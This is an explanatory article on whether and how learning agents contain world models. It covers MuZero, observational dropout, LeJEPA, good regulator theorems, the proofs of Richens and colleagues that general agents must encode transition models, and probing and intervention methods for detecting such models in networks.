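### MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero learns a model of this kind on a large scale. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It has three parts:

- s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ): an encoder turns the observations so far into a hidden state.
- rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ): a transition model takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
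- pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ): a third network reads off a policy (how promising each next move is) and a value.

In training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, feeds the actions through g for five steps, and compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with targets from the game and from its own search. Training never compares a hidden state with the board or the screen, so the hidden states don't have to match the true state or contain enough to redraw an observation. To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in the model and extends the promising ones. It simulates 800 continuations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

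MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, although AlphaZero had been given the rules. It also beat the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. The Go result is the most informative about the model, because MuZero still played as well as AlphaZero did with a perfect model when given up to ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. A network can therefore learn enough about Go to plan its moves without having to predict the board. Grimm and colleagues partly explain this by showing that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on the model's error in the values of policies.

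A low training error doesn't guarantee a value-equivalent model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. It compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned. The predictions were nearly perfect over one or two steps, but the error grew over five or ten, even for the agent's own policy. The error was also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training misjudged the better policies that the same agents later learned, which suggests that searching harder in the early model would not have found those policies.

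He and colleagues also tested planning directly. MuZero's search normally favours moves that its policy network rates highly. When they removed this preference and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, the search worked to some extent on the pole task and failed completely on the other two. The same search did far better with the true dynamics. The preference therefore also keeps the search in situations where the model is accurate, much as Dreamer 4's penalty keeps its policy close to human play. He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the agent a richer way to compute values and policies, and less by letting it discover better behaviour. This seems too pessimistic for Go, where MuZero did well with longer searches, although those searches also relied on its policy and value networks.

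The example of the coloured walls would lead one to expect these limits. MuZero's model learned from the agent's own behaviour and is good at evaluating similar behaviour. Later systems added further training objectives. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), EfficientZero also penalizes the squared difference between the model's predicted hidden state and the one the encoder computes from the real next observation. One hypothesis, from He and colleagues, is that richer training signals of this sort help a model generalize when data are scarce. DreamerV3's reliance on reconstructing its input suggests the same. A model can ignore much of its environment, but it may learn what it needs faster if it has to predict more than that.

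### A predictor that nobody trained to predict

Unlike MuZero's model, which was trained to predict rewards, values and moves, the model in Freeman, Metz and Ha's *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) had no prediction targets. Their method, *observational dropout*, gave the agent the real observation at each step only with some probability p. Otherwise, a second network, the model, computed a substitute from the last observation, real or substituted, and the last action. The policy had no input indicating which kind of observation it was getting. Both networks learned only from the total reward. Their idea was that the model would start to predict if prediction helped the agent.

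One task was to swing up a pole hanging from a cart and then balance it. Agents that saw 10% of the real observations still managed this, and those that saw 5% succeeded about half the time. To find out what the second network had learned, Freeman and colleagues used it as a simulator, trained new policies entirely inside it, and tested them on the real task. The best of these policies swung the pole up and balanced it briefly. Policies transferred successfully more often when the network came from an agent that had seen few real observations, since an agent that sees most of them doesn't need a predictor. On this test, some of the networks beat a network of the same size that had been explicitly trained to predict, but not one ten times wider.

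In one of the simulated worlds, the network wrongly predicted that the pole would come to rest at a tilt. Balancing is easy near the upright position, and an occasional observation of the real pole is enough to correct mistakes, so training for reward did little to make the network accurate there. Swinging the pole up is harder, and the network captured those dynamics well enough to be useful.

In the second task, the agent collected apples and avoided fires on a grid, seeing only a five-by-five patch at a time. When the agent moves one square, the correct prediction is mostly the same picture shifted by one square. A typical convolutional network, which applies the same small rule everywhere in the picture, learned this shift for moves down and to the right but not for the other directions. An agent can reach many apples that way. A fully connected network, with almost nine times as many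 parameters and no such built-in rule, produced outputs with no recognizable relation to the next view, but agents that used it scored almost as well as those that used the convolutional network.

The third task was the car-racing game from 2018, with frames compressed as before. The agent could still get around the track when it missed 70% of the frames. The second network's outputs, decoded into images, showed small shifts of the car and upcoming bends. In one case they showed a nonexistent bend until a real frame corrected the error. They also tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view.

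So reward alone can produce a rough transition model that is accurate mainly where accuracy increases reward. But Freeman and colleagues designed the agent in ways that encouraged such a model to form. They put a network where predictions would be useful, made its output take the form of an observation, and usually kept the policy too small to use a more cryptic output. The experiment leaves open whether a transition model would form in an agent without a network placed there. The fully connected network also shows that, even in an agent with one, the learned model may be useful without being readable.

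### When a network has to find the true variables

In the work discussed so far, training left the network free to choose how to represent the environment. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) derives conditions under which the network has almost no such freedom. LeJEPA learns latent vectors without reconstructing images. It trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two related views, such as video frames a moment apart. It also pushes the vectors towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, because otherwise the encoder could succeed by giving every frame the same vector.

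Suppose that a few hidden variables z, such as positions and angles, generate everything the camera sees. Suppose also that they are independent, that each has a Gaussian distribution, and that they change between views according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much carries over. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved that the encoder then does best exactly when its vector equals Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. To see why, split each entry of the vector into a part that is linear in z, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, which make up shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of its variance. The correlation between the two views is then

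w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

Since ρ² and ρ³ are smaller than ρ, giving any share to a nonlinear distortion lowers the total. The best encoder's output is therefore a linear function of the variables, however complicated the process that turned them into pixels.

Within a broader class of worlds, where the variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change with additive noise, the guarantee holds only if the variables are Gaussian. In an experiment with a simulated two-jointed robot arm, a linear formula in the two joint angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the learned vectors when the training images came from Gaussian angles, but never more than 50% when they came from an arm moving towards goals. Even then, one could still read each angle from the vectors with fair accuracy at the best settings. Agents in training mostly produce goal-directed data, for which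 the guarantee fails.

The theorem concerns the state representation, so a network would still have to learn how actions change the state. Even in the ideal case, the rotation means that each entry of the vector may mix both joint angles. An interpreter would then have to find the right combination of entries to recover either angle.

### Models of the agent and its environment together

A network can also model the agent, or the agent and environment together, instead of the environment alone. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things to predict: what the agent will observe given any actions it might take, what the agent will do given any observations it might receive, and what will happen when this particular agent acts in this particular environment. The smallest sufficient model can be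 very different in each case.

Their example is a hidden coin. One action flips the coin again and the other leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets an unreliable reading of the result. If the reading is right 80% of the time, each reading of heads multiplies the odds of heads by four, so one reading makes heads 80% likely, two make it 94% and three 98%. The agent could leave the coin alone indefinitely, so a model that covers every possible sequence of actions has to distinguish infinitely many degrees of belief.

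Now suppose the agent follows a fixed routine of flipping the coin, leaving it alone once or twice, and flipping again, so it never gets more than three readings of the same flip. Baltieri and colleagues show that five states are enough to predict everything that happens between this agent and the coin. The corresponding model of the environment needs the same five, plus one for anything this agent would never do. They prove more generally that a model of the agent and environment together always determines the environment model restricted to what the agent does.

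Such an agent could have a perfect model of every situation it ever gets into without having a full model of the coin. An interpreter who searched for the full model would not find it, and might conclude that the agent only follows a routine. Watching the agent behave normally would not reveal the gaps in its model, but they would matter as soon as somebody changed its policy.

### Looking for a model in unfamiliar terms

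A network may therefore contain a good model that looks nothing like a person's description of the environment. In the grid world, a probe for wall colour would fail even though the robot's model contains everything the robot needs. A probe for the board might fail on MuZero because its model also leaves out information it doesn't need, or because the model encodes the board in a form the probe can't read.

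This argument can also be misused to excuse any failed test as harmless simplification. Bisimulation guards against this by allowing a network to merge two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to states that also meet this condition. For example, some networks trained on board games merge positions that have the same legal moves. This is harmless if playing the same move in each position again leads to positions with the same legal moves, and so on to the end of the game. But if the legal moves differ three moves later, the network has lost information it will need.

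## Must a capable agent contain a model of its environment?

The agents discussed so far were designed to learn a model of their environment. An agent designed without a component for this might still learn a model, or it might become just as capable without one. Examining individual networks cannot rule out the second possibility, so several researchers have tried to prove that competence requires a model. Their theorems use different definitions of a model and assume different levels of competence.

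### Brooks's alternative

Rodney Brooks held that the world is its own best model. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) discusses a way of building robots that fits this view, the *subsumption architecture*, in which layers of simple behaviours each connect sensors fairly directly to motors. In a vacuum cleaner, one layer might drive the robot forward, a second might turn it away when the bumper touches something, and a third might steer it towards the charger's infrared signal when the battery runs low. None of these layers stores a floor plan, so the robot has nothing to update if someone moves a chair. It detects the chair by bumping into it, wherever it now stands.

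According to Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) in *General agents contain world models*, Brooks proposed that all intelligent behaviour can come from such loops of perception and action. They concede that the success of model-free agents has largely supported this view. Artificial life, a field that builds simple lifelike systems, offers further support. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that the field has produced many systems that perform tasks without any apparent model.

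But looking at the world again only shows its present state. The robot can see where the chair is, but not what would happen if it pushed the chair, unless it tries. If an agent needs a model, it is probably to predict the effects of actions it hasn't tried.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

An influential early theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded from it that a brain must form models of its environment to keep its owner alive efficiently.

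Their setting has three variables. Suppose a device controls the temperature of a room. S is the weather, R is what the device does, and Z is the resulting temperature, which S and R determine together. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when Z has the lowest possible entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy is zero if the temperature is always the same, and it rises as the probability spreads over more temperatures.

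The proof has two steps. Suppose that in cold weather the device sometimes heats the room to 20 degrees and sometimes leaves it at 12. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two temperatures is more common overall, because shifting probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one reduces entropy. An optimal device therefore produces only one temperature for each kind of weather. It might still alternate between two heaters with the same effect, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity, and the simplest optimal device does without it. What remains is a function that assigns one action to each kind of weather:

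R = h(S)

Conant and Ashby call the device a model of the weather because its actions are the weather's events "seen through a mapping".

The proof does not require h to assign different actions to different weather. If closing the shutters keeps the room at 20 degrees whatever the weather, a device that always closes them achieves an entropy of zero and could hardly be simpler. It therefore counts as a model of the weather, even though it contains no information about the weather. Richens and colleagues raise the same objection and do not consider a deterministic policy meaningful evidence of a model. The measure of success is also odd, since a device that keeps the room at a steady 45 degrees does equally well.

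Conant and Ashby listed other criteria for successful regulation and remarked that a model could be defined in so many ways that one could make almost any claim true "simply by adjusting the definitions". They thought their own definition worth singling out, but it is too weak to support their conclusion about brains.

### A repair that forces the agent to remember

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out another gap in the proof, which gives the regulator direct access to S and so leaves it nothing to reconstruct. If the regulator receives only observations X, the simplest optimal regulator bases its actions on P(S | X), the probability of each state given the observations. It therefore behaves as if it first estimated the state and then acted on that estimate, though it might arrive at the same actions in some other way.

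To force the agent to have a model, Wentworth gives it information in two stages. The agent first receives X and stores a summary, M. Later it receives Y, which determines the task, and has to act on M and Y alone.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner glances into the study in the morning. Depending on what it sees, the chance that the study is dusty is either 60% or 70%. In the afternoon, its owner offers 35 points for cleaning the study if it is dusty, with a penalty of 65 points for cleaning it if it is already clean. Cleaning is then worthwhile only if the chance of dust is above 65%. The right decision depends on what the robot saw, so M must distinguish the two glances. If the owner might offer any combination of reward and penalty, M must distinguish every pair of glances that imply different probabilities. If M should also store as little as possible, it should not distinguish glances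 that imply the same probabilities, so it leaves out details such as the colour of the curtains. M then corresponds exactly to P(S | X), and the agent has to store it.

This M represents the state as degrees of belief. It would include a transition model only if S covered facts about how the environment works and the possible tasks depended on those facts. Wentworth also assumes that the agent decides optimally and stores as little as possible, but ordinary training guarantees neither. Without the minimal-storage assumption, M must still separate different beliefs but may also contain other things. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* relaxes a condition of the original theorem by letting chance affect the outcome.

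The repair works because the agent does not know its task in advance. The device with the shutters could ignore the weather because it had only one task.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues also rely on a variety of tasks, but they prove that the agent needs a transition model. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that the agent can observe the full state and get from any state to any other. The probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′ does not change over time.

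The agent receives a goal along with its history of states and actions. The simplest goals name a set of states or actions and require the agent to reach it now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also include alternative sequences. For example, "Clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger, or do the same with the living room first" has a depth of three.

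Richens and colleagues assume that the agent acts without randomness and that, for every goal up to depth n,

Pr(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × Pr(the best possible agent achieves it)

The number δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent achieves some goal 70% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 63% of the time. There are no assumptions about the agent's training or internal structure.

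One can then work out P from the agent's choices. Suppose that when our robot rolls forward from the edge of a carpet, it gets onto the carpet with probability 0.7 and otherwise gets stuck at the edge. An interviewer who does not know this number gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. In both, the robot has to roll forward from the edge ten times, returning to the edge in between. One alternative requires *at most k* successes and the other requires *more than k*. They also require different first actions, say turning left or right, so the robot's first action reveals which alternative it has chosen.

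The robot can always get back to the edge eventually, so its chance of success depends only on P and k:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than k |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most k |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

The interviewer raises k one step at a time, and the robot's choice flips at 7. Dividing 7 by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.7. One version of the procedure subtracts half a success first, which gives 0.65 here but makes little difference over many tries. With ten tries the estimate is fairly coarse, because the choice would flip at the same point for any P between about 0.65 and 0.74.

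The method works even if the robot makes some mistakes. With δ = 0.2, the robot would still have to flip at 7, because the worse alternative at 6 or 7 would fall too far short of the better one. With δ = 0.5, it could flip at 6, 7 or 8. The interviewer sees only the robot's first action, never its attempts to get onto the carpet, so the information about the carpet must come from the policy.

### How accurate the model must be

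Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state yields a complete transition model. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of each probability satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Each try adds two sub-goals, reaching the edge and getting a particular result, and the first action adds one more. Ten tries therefore require a depth of 21, and a hundred require 201. For P = 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

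| Failure rate δ | Depth 21 | Depth 201 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.048 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

Even an unreliable agent may therefore have to encode an accurate model if it can handle long goals. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent at depth 201 has the same error bound as a perfect agent at depth 21. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than this bound suggests, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

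Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the bound at depth 201 is also about 0.01, even for a perfect agent, so the agent need not distinguish a one-in-a-hundred event from an impossible one. The bound is zero for transitions that always or never happen, because any agent with δ below 1 must avoid alternatives that cannot succeed.

An agent whose goals all concern the very next step, however, does not need a transition model. It needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Suppose every action available to the robot leads onto the carpet with the same probability. Any action is then optimal for the goal of being on the carpet next, whether that probability is 1% or 99%, so the probability cannot be inferred from the robot's choice. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals puts no limits on any individual transition probability.

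### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. As the agents became able to handle longer goals, the average error in the recovered model fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4%.

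Every agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. Longer goals hardly reduced the first group's error, which was still 0.155 at depth 600, because the procedure cannot recover what an agent has not learned.

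These agents were model-based, however. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to calculate which alternative was more likely to succeed. The procedure then worked backwards from the agents' decisions to the probabilities. The experiment shows that the extraction works on imperfect agents, but the claim that a model-free agent would form a model rests on the theorem alone.

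### Random policies and hidden states

Real agents often act with some randomness and rarely see the full state. Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

If the agent can randomize, the competence requirement is stricter, and δ must be below 0.5. Suppose the robot chooses between "at most k" and "more than k" by flipping a coin. It succeeds half the time whatever P is, and even the best possible agent can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so the robot's failure rate on these goals is never above 0.5. Yet its choices contain no information about the carpet. An agent that chooses blindly but never randomizes will have a higher failure rate for some values of k, because it will choose an alternative that almost never succeeds. The result for δ = 0.9 in the table above therefore depends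 on the assumption that the agent never randomizes.

Below 0.5, a model can still be recovered, but with a larger error. For P = 0.7, a hundred tries and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.07, compared with 0.048 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough if the agent is deterministic. "At most seven successes in ten tries" stands for a long list of alternatives, one for each possible order of successes and failures. The interviewer can instead offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If P = 0.7, the probability of ten successes in a row is 2.8%, of two failures in a row 9%, and of three failures in a row 2.7%. A perfect agent would therefore choose two failures over ten successes, but ten successes over three failures. Those two choices place P between about 0.70 and 0.755. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to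 (log n)/n.

The extension to hidden states is harder to interpret. It holds even if all states look the same to the agent, so it never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals set no time limit. After the first action, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the edge of the carpet and roll forward as often as necessary, and no other strategy is more likely to succeed. Only the first decision requires knowledge. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without realizing it, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

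The goals also refer to the true states of the environment. If they referred to the agent's observations, and all states looked the same, every policy would be equally good and the agent would need no model. So the theorem shows only that an agent needs information about hidden transitions if its success depends on them. This is a weaker and less surprising claim than that an agent with a limited view must work out the parts of the environment it cannot observe.

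### New goals and new environments

As Richens and colleagues summarize it, Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model. Such a model represents which variables influence which.

A transition model may lack information about cause and effect. Suppose that in the robot's flat, an open window and a dusty floor usually occur together. To choose well between goals, the robot needs to know how often each combination follows from its actions. It does not need to know whether the open window lets in the dust or whether the owner opens the window on noticing dust. The same transition probabilities are compatible with both explanations. The difference matters if someone nails the window shut, because the floor will then stay cleaner only if the window was letting in the dust.

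Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent could therefore have an accurate transition model of its environment and still fail when the environment changes.

### How demanding is the assumption of competence?

Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent, one that can achieve a wide range of long goals, must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its training method. Model-free training could still produce a general agent, but that agent would have learned a model during training. They also infer that no agent can be reliably general in an environment too complex to model.

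The theorem applies only to agents that meet its condition, and many actual agents do not because they have only one goal. Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing agent has no input for goals, so an interviewer cannot offer it alternatives. The agent that Baltieri and colleagues describe is also excluded, because it follows a fixed routine of flipping a coin and leaving it alone. Such agents may contain models, but they may also work without them, like the device that always closes the shutters.

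The requirement that the agent can get from any state to any other rules out environments with irreversible mistakes, such as one where a vacuum cleaner can fall down the stairs or one where an agent can die in Doom. The proof depends on this requirement because the agent must be able to repeat the same action from the same state as often as necessary.

The goals also cover every detail of the state. In the grid world with coloured walls, the robot could reach the charger using a model that gets the colours wrong. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, however, a competent agent must also handle goals such as "arrive at square 2 while the walls are red more than three times out of ten", so it needs to know how the colours change. An agent that is competent at a narrower range of goals needs a correspondingly narrower model, which makes the theorem consistent with the work on value equivalence.

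Richens and colleagues defend the result by pointing out that the proof uses only a small fraction of the possible goals, about n for each transition. Competence at a modest set of simple goals would be enough, and other sets might also work. But these are peculiar goals that robots are not trained or tested on, such as getting stuck at a carpet at least three times out of ten, and good performance on ordinary tasks does not establish that a robot could achieve them. The experiment suggests that a model can be recovered from an agent that fails some of the goals, but it tested only agents already known to have one.

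Brooks's view is strongest where an agent has time to explore. The extraction works because the robot must commit to one alternative before its first attempt. A robot that knew nothing about carpets could still choose well in an unfamiliar flat if it could try the carpet a few times first. Such a robot does not meet the condition on arrival, because it would choose badly if it had to commit at once. It must remember what it learns from its attempts, but it does not need a model of the flat in advance.

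### Information in a policy and a model in use

If an agent meets the condition, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues state that this does not show how the agent uses the information, and in particular does not show that the agent plans with it.

A lookup table illustrates the difference. The environment in their experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, including zeros. With ten tries, the interviewer needs about ten choices for each probability, so a table with about 20,000 entries could store all the necessary first actions. Another 400 entries could store which way to go from each state to reach any other. An agent made up only of these tables would handle all of the interviewer's goals, and the procedure would recover a model from it. But the agent would never predict anything, just like the vacuum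 cleaner that looked up its actions in a table.

The table contains a transition model only in the sense that someone else could work one out from it. This is still more than Conant and Ashby established, because nobody could learn anything about the weather from the brick that holds the shutters closed.

One reply is that nobody could build such a table for a fully general agent. By Cifuentes's count, the number of goals with just two alternatives grows as 2 raised to the product of 2n and the number of state-action pairs. In the same small environment, at depth 21, that gives more than 10^1,200 goals. No network can store a separate answer for each, so an agent that is good at all of them must compute its answers from something more compact. A transition model is an obvious candidate, since it is small and works for any goal.

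This is a good argument, but it is not part of the theorem. It requires competence at far more goals than the proof uses, and it assumes a limit on the size of the network that does not appear in the proof. It also does not rule out an agent that stores reusable routes between states, with rough estimates of how often each one works, and combines them without simulating any steps. One could still recover the transition probabilities from such an agent if it chose well enough.

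Another reply is that how an agent arrives at its choices doesn't matter if they are the same as those of an agent with a model. Some theorems in decision theory support this reply by showing that if an agent's choices are sufficiently consistent, one can describe it as having certain beliefs and preferences. Similarly, Virgo and colleagues show that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator in a particular way. But being able to interpret an agent in some way does not establish that it has learned anything. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts completely at random. Their own theorem avoids this problem because it recovers the real transition probabilities, which an agent could match only by having information about them.

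The procedure can also miss an existing model. An agent might predict its environment well but plan too badly for its choices to meet the condition. To find such a model, or to tell a lookup table from a network that predicts, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity as well as its policy, using probes to read that activity and interventions to change it.

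## What would count as evidence that a network contains a world model?

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with five positions, numbered 1 to 5, and always starts at 1. A network receives the robot's moves so far, each of them L (left) or R (right), and learns to predict for each direction whether the next move would hit a wall. Its training data don't include the robot's position. The network might still keep track of the position, or it might rely on heuristics such as "after four Rs in a row, expect a wall on the right". Accurate predictions alone wouldn't show that it tracks position, since a large enough lookup table could make them too.

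### Reading a position from the network's activity

To look for the position inside the network, a researcher can train a probe. The researcher runs the network on several thousand lists of moves, each time recording the activity at one layer, a list of numbers h, together with the robot's true position. The network's own weights stay fixed. A *linear* probe gives each of the five positions a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant:

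scores = Ah + b

Training adjusts A and b so that the true position tends to get the highest score. The probe's accuracy is the share of correct answers on lists of moves it was not trained on.

An accuracy figure means little without a comparison. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether an accuracy such as 87.8% is high or low. If the robot spends 85% of its time at position 1, always guessing "1" is almost as accurate.

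### When the input already contains the answer

A probe may also succeed because the position was easy to read from the moves all along. Suppose first that the corridor has no walls and the numbering continues past both ends. Then

position = 1 + (number of Rs) − (number of Ls)

If a quantity is a weighted sum of the moves, a linear probe can recover it from the raw list of moves. The probe can also recover it from any network activity that preserves the list in a simple form, so its success shows nothing about what the network has learned.

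With walls, a move into a wall leaves the robot where it is:

| Moves | Position without walls | Position with walls |
|---|---|---|
| LL | −1 | 1 |
| LR | 1 | 2 |
| RL | 1 | 1 |
| RR | 3 | 3 |

A linear function of the two moves has the form c + ax₁ + bx₂, where x₁ and x₂ are 1 for R and 0 for L. Its values for LL and RR add up to 2c + a + b, and so do its values for LR and RL. With walls, the positions after LL and RR add up to 4, but those after LR and RL add up to 3, so no linear function of the moves gives the position. If a linear function of the network's activity does give it, the network's computation must have taken the wall into account.

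Training a probe on the raw moves is still worthwhile, because even a linear probe can succeed on two raw moves if it only has to pick one of the positions. The best linear fit gives 0.75, 2.25, 1.25 and 2.75 for the four cases, and rounding each value gives the correct position.

A linear probe that reads the moves directly cannot give the correct final position for every list of six. LLLLRR and RRRRLL both end at 3, while LRRLLR and RLLRRL both end at 2. At every step, one list in each pair has L and the other has R, so the probe's scores for position 3 add up to the same total for both pairs, as do its scores for position 2. To get the first pair right, the total for position 3 would have to be higher than the total for position 2, but to get the second pair right, it would have to be lower.

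A probe may do better on the network's activity than on the raw moves even if training the network contributed nothing. An untrained network also combines the moves in nonlinear ways, and a probe may be able to recover the position from the result. Belinkov cites several experiments in which probes recovered a good deal of information from randomized networks. Similarly, Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing agent drove about as well with an untrained memory network as with a trained one. To isolate the effect of training, researchers can train a second probe on the same network with random weights and credit training only with the difference between the two probes' accuracy.

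### When the probe does the work

The probe may also compute the position rather than read it from the network. If the network's activity is just a stored copy of the moves, a powerful enough probe can learn the rules of the corridor from its own training examples.

To measure this risk, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second, meaningless task. They used ELMo, a language network that turns each word in a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to read the word's part of speech from that list, choosing among 45 tags. For the *control task*, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorize them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

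| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo.

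A simple probe is better for testing whether the network has turned the robot's moves into a position. Some researchers think probes should be as powerful as possible. According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activity contains. That may be true, but a stored list of moves contains all the information about the robot's position and is not a model of the corridor.

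Selectivity also depends on more than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the activity may itself encode what a probe needs for the random task. For example, if it is easy to tell from the activity which word ELMo is processing, the random tags will be easy to learn too. Control tasks also need adapting when the probed fact isn't a property of single words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would work when inserted into another run. Early states worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing how early a state came. To control for this, the study trained other probes on the real labels shuffled among states from the same step. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their controls. The corridor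 needs a similar control because the number of moves limits where the robot can be. For example, it can't be at position 5 before its fourth move.

### Li and colleagues' definition

Li and colleagues turn these precautions into a definition of a world model, in the sense of a state representation. Its parts are:

- W, the world: the corridor with the robot in it.
- X, the observation: the list of moves. A function α leads from W to X.
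- Z, the internal activity. The network computes its output Y in two stages, f₁ from X to Z and f₂ from Z to Y.
- M, the simplified model: a number from 1 to 5. A function φ₁ leads from W to M by looking up where the robot is, and a function g, the probe, leads from Z to M.

The network contains the world model M if both routes from the world to the model give the same result:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w)

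In the corridor, this means that the position read from the network's activity matches the robot's actual position. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately, and the rest of their behaviour may come from heuristics.

Both g and φ₁ must belong to a class of simple functions chosen in advance. Usually g is linear, while φ₁ might be anything a person can describe or label. Without this restriction, one could pick any g, define φ₁ as whatever it returns, and find a "world model" in every network.

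A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function obtains M directly from X. Position in the corridor without walls fails this condition, and many physical systems may fail it too, though less obviously. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Floris Takens about systems that evolve by a fixed smooth rule. If n numbers describe the state, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity contain a faithful, though possibly distorted, copy of the whole system. A pendulum's state is an angle and a speed, so five readings of the angle are enough. A network that only stored its last five inputs would then seem to contain a model of the pendulum.

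The model is *emergent* if no simple function computes M from the output Y. If the network's task were to report the robot's position, we would expect to find the position inside it. In our example, however, the correct output is the same at positions 2, 3 and 4 (no wall in either direction), so the output does not determine the position.

A *local* world model holds only for some states of the world. The network might track the position correctly on short lists of moves but not on long ones, or a network that handles many kinds of text might represent positions only when the text is about corridors. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

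### Editing the activity

None of these conditions requires the network to use its model. A probe may find the position in activity that later layers ignore. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' activity. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found something similar in the language model Gemma. A linear probe could distinguish earlier gains and losses that had been realized from those that existed only on paper, a difference that affects how much risk people take. But pushing the activity in the corresponding direction did not reliably change the model's risky choices.

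An intervention tests whether the later layers use the encoded position. On a run that ends at position 3, the researcher changes the network's activity until the probe reads 5, then runs the remaining layers. If those layers use the encoded position, the network will predict a wall on the right. That result would be stronger evidence than a successful probe because the input has not changed, so a rule that uses only the moves would still predict no wall.

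Li and colleagues call a world model *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, and *causally complete* if it determines all of it. In the corridor, the position fixes both predictions, so the model could be causally complete. Their example of a model that is causal but not causally complete comes from a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network generated negative text when researchers held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron influenced the tone but did not determine the next character.

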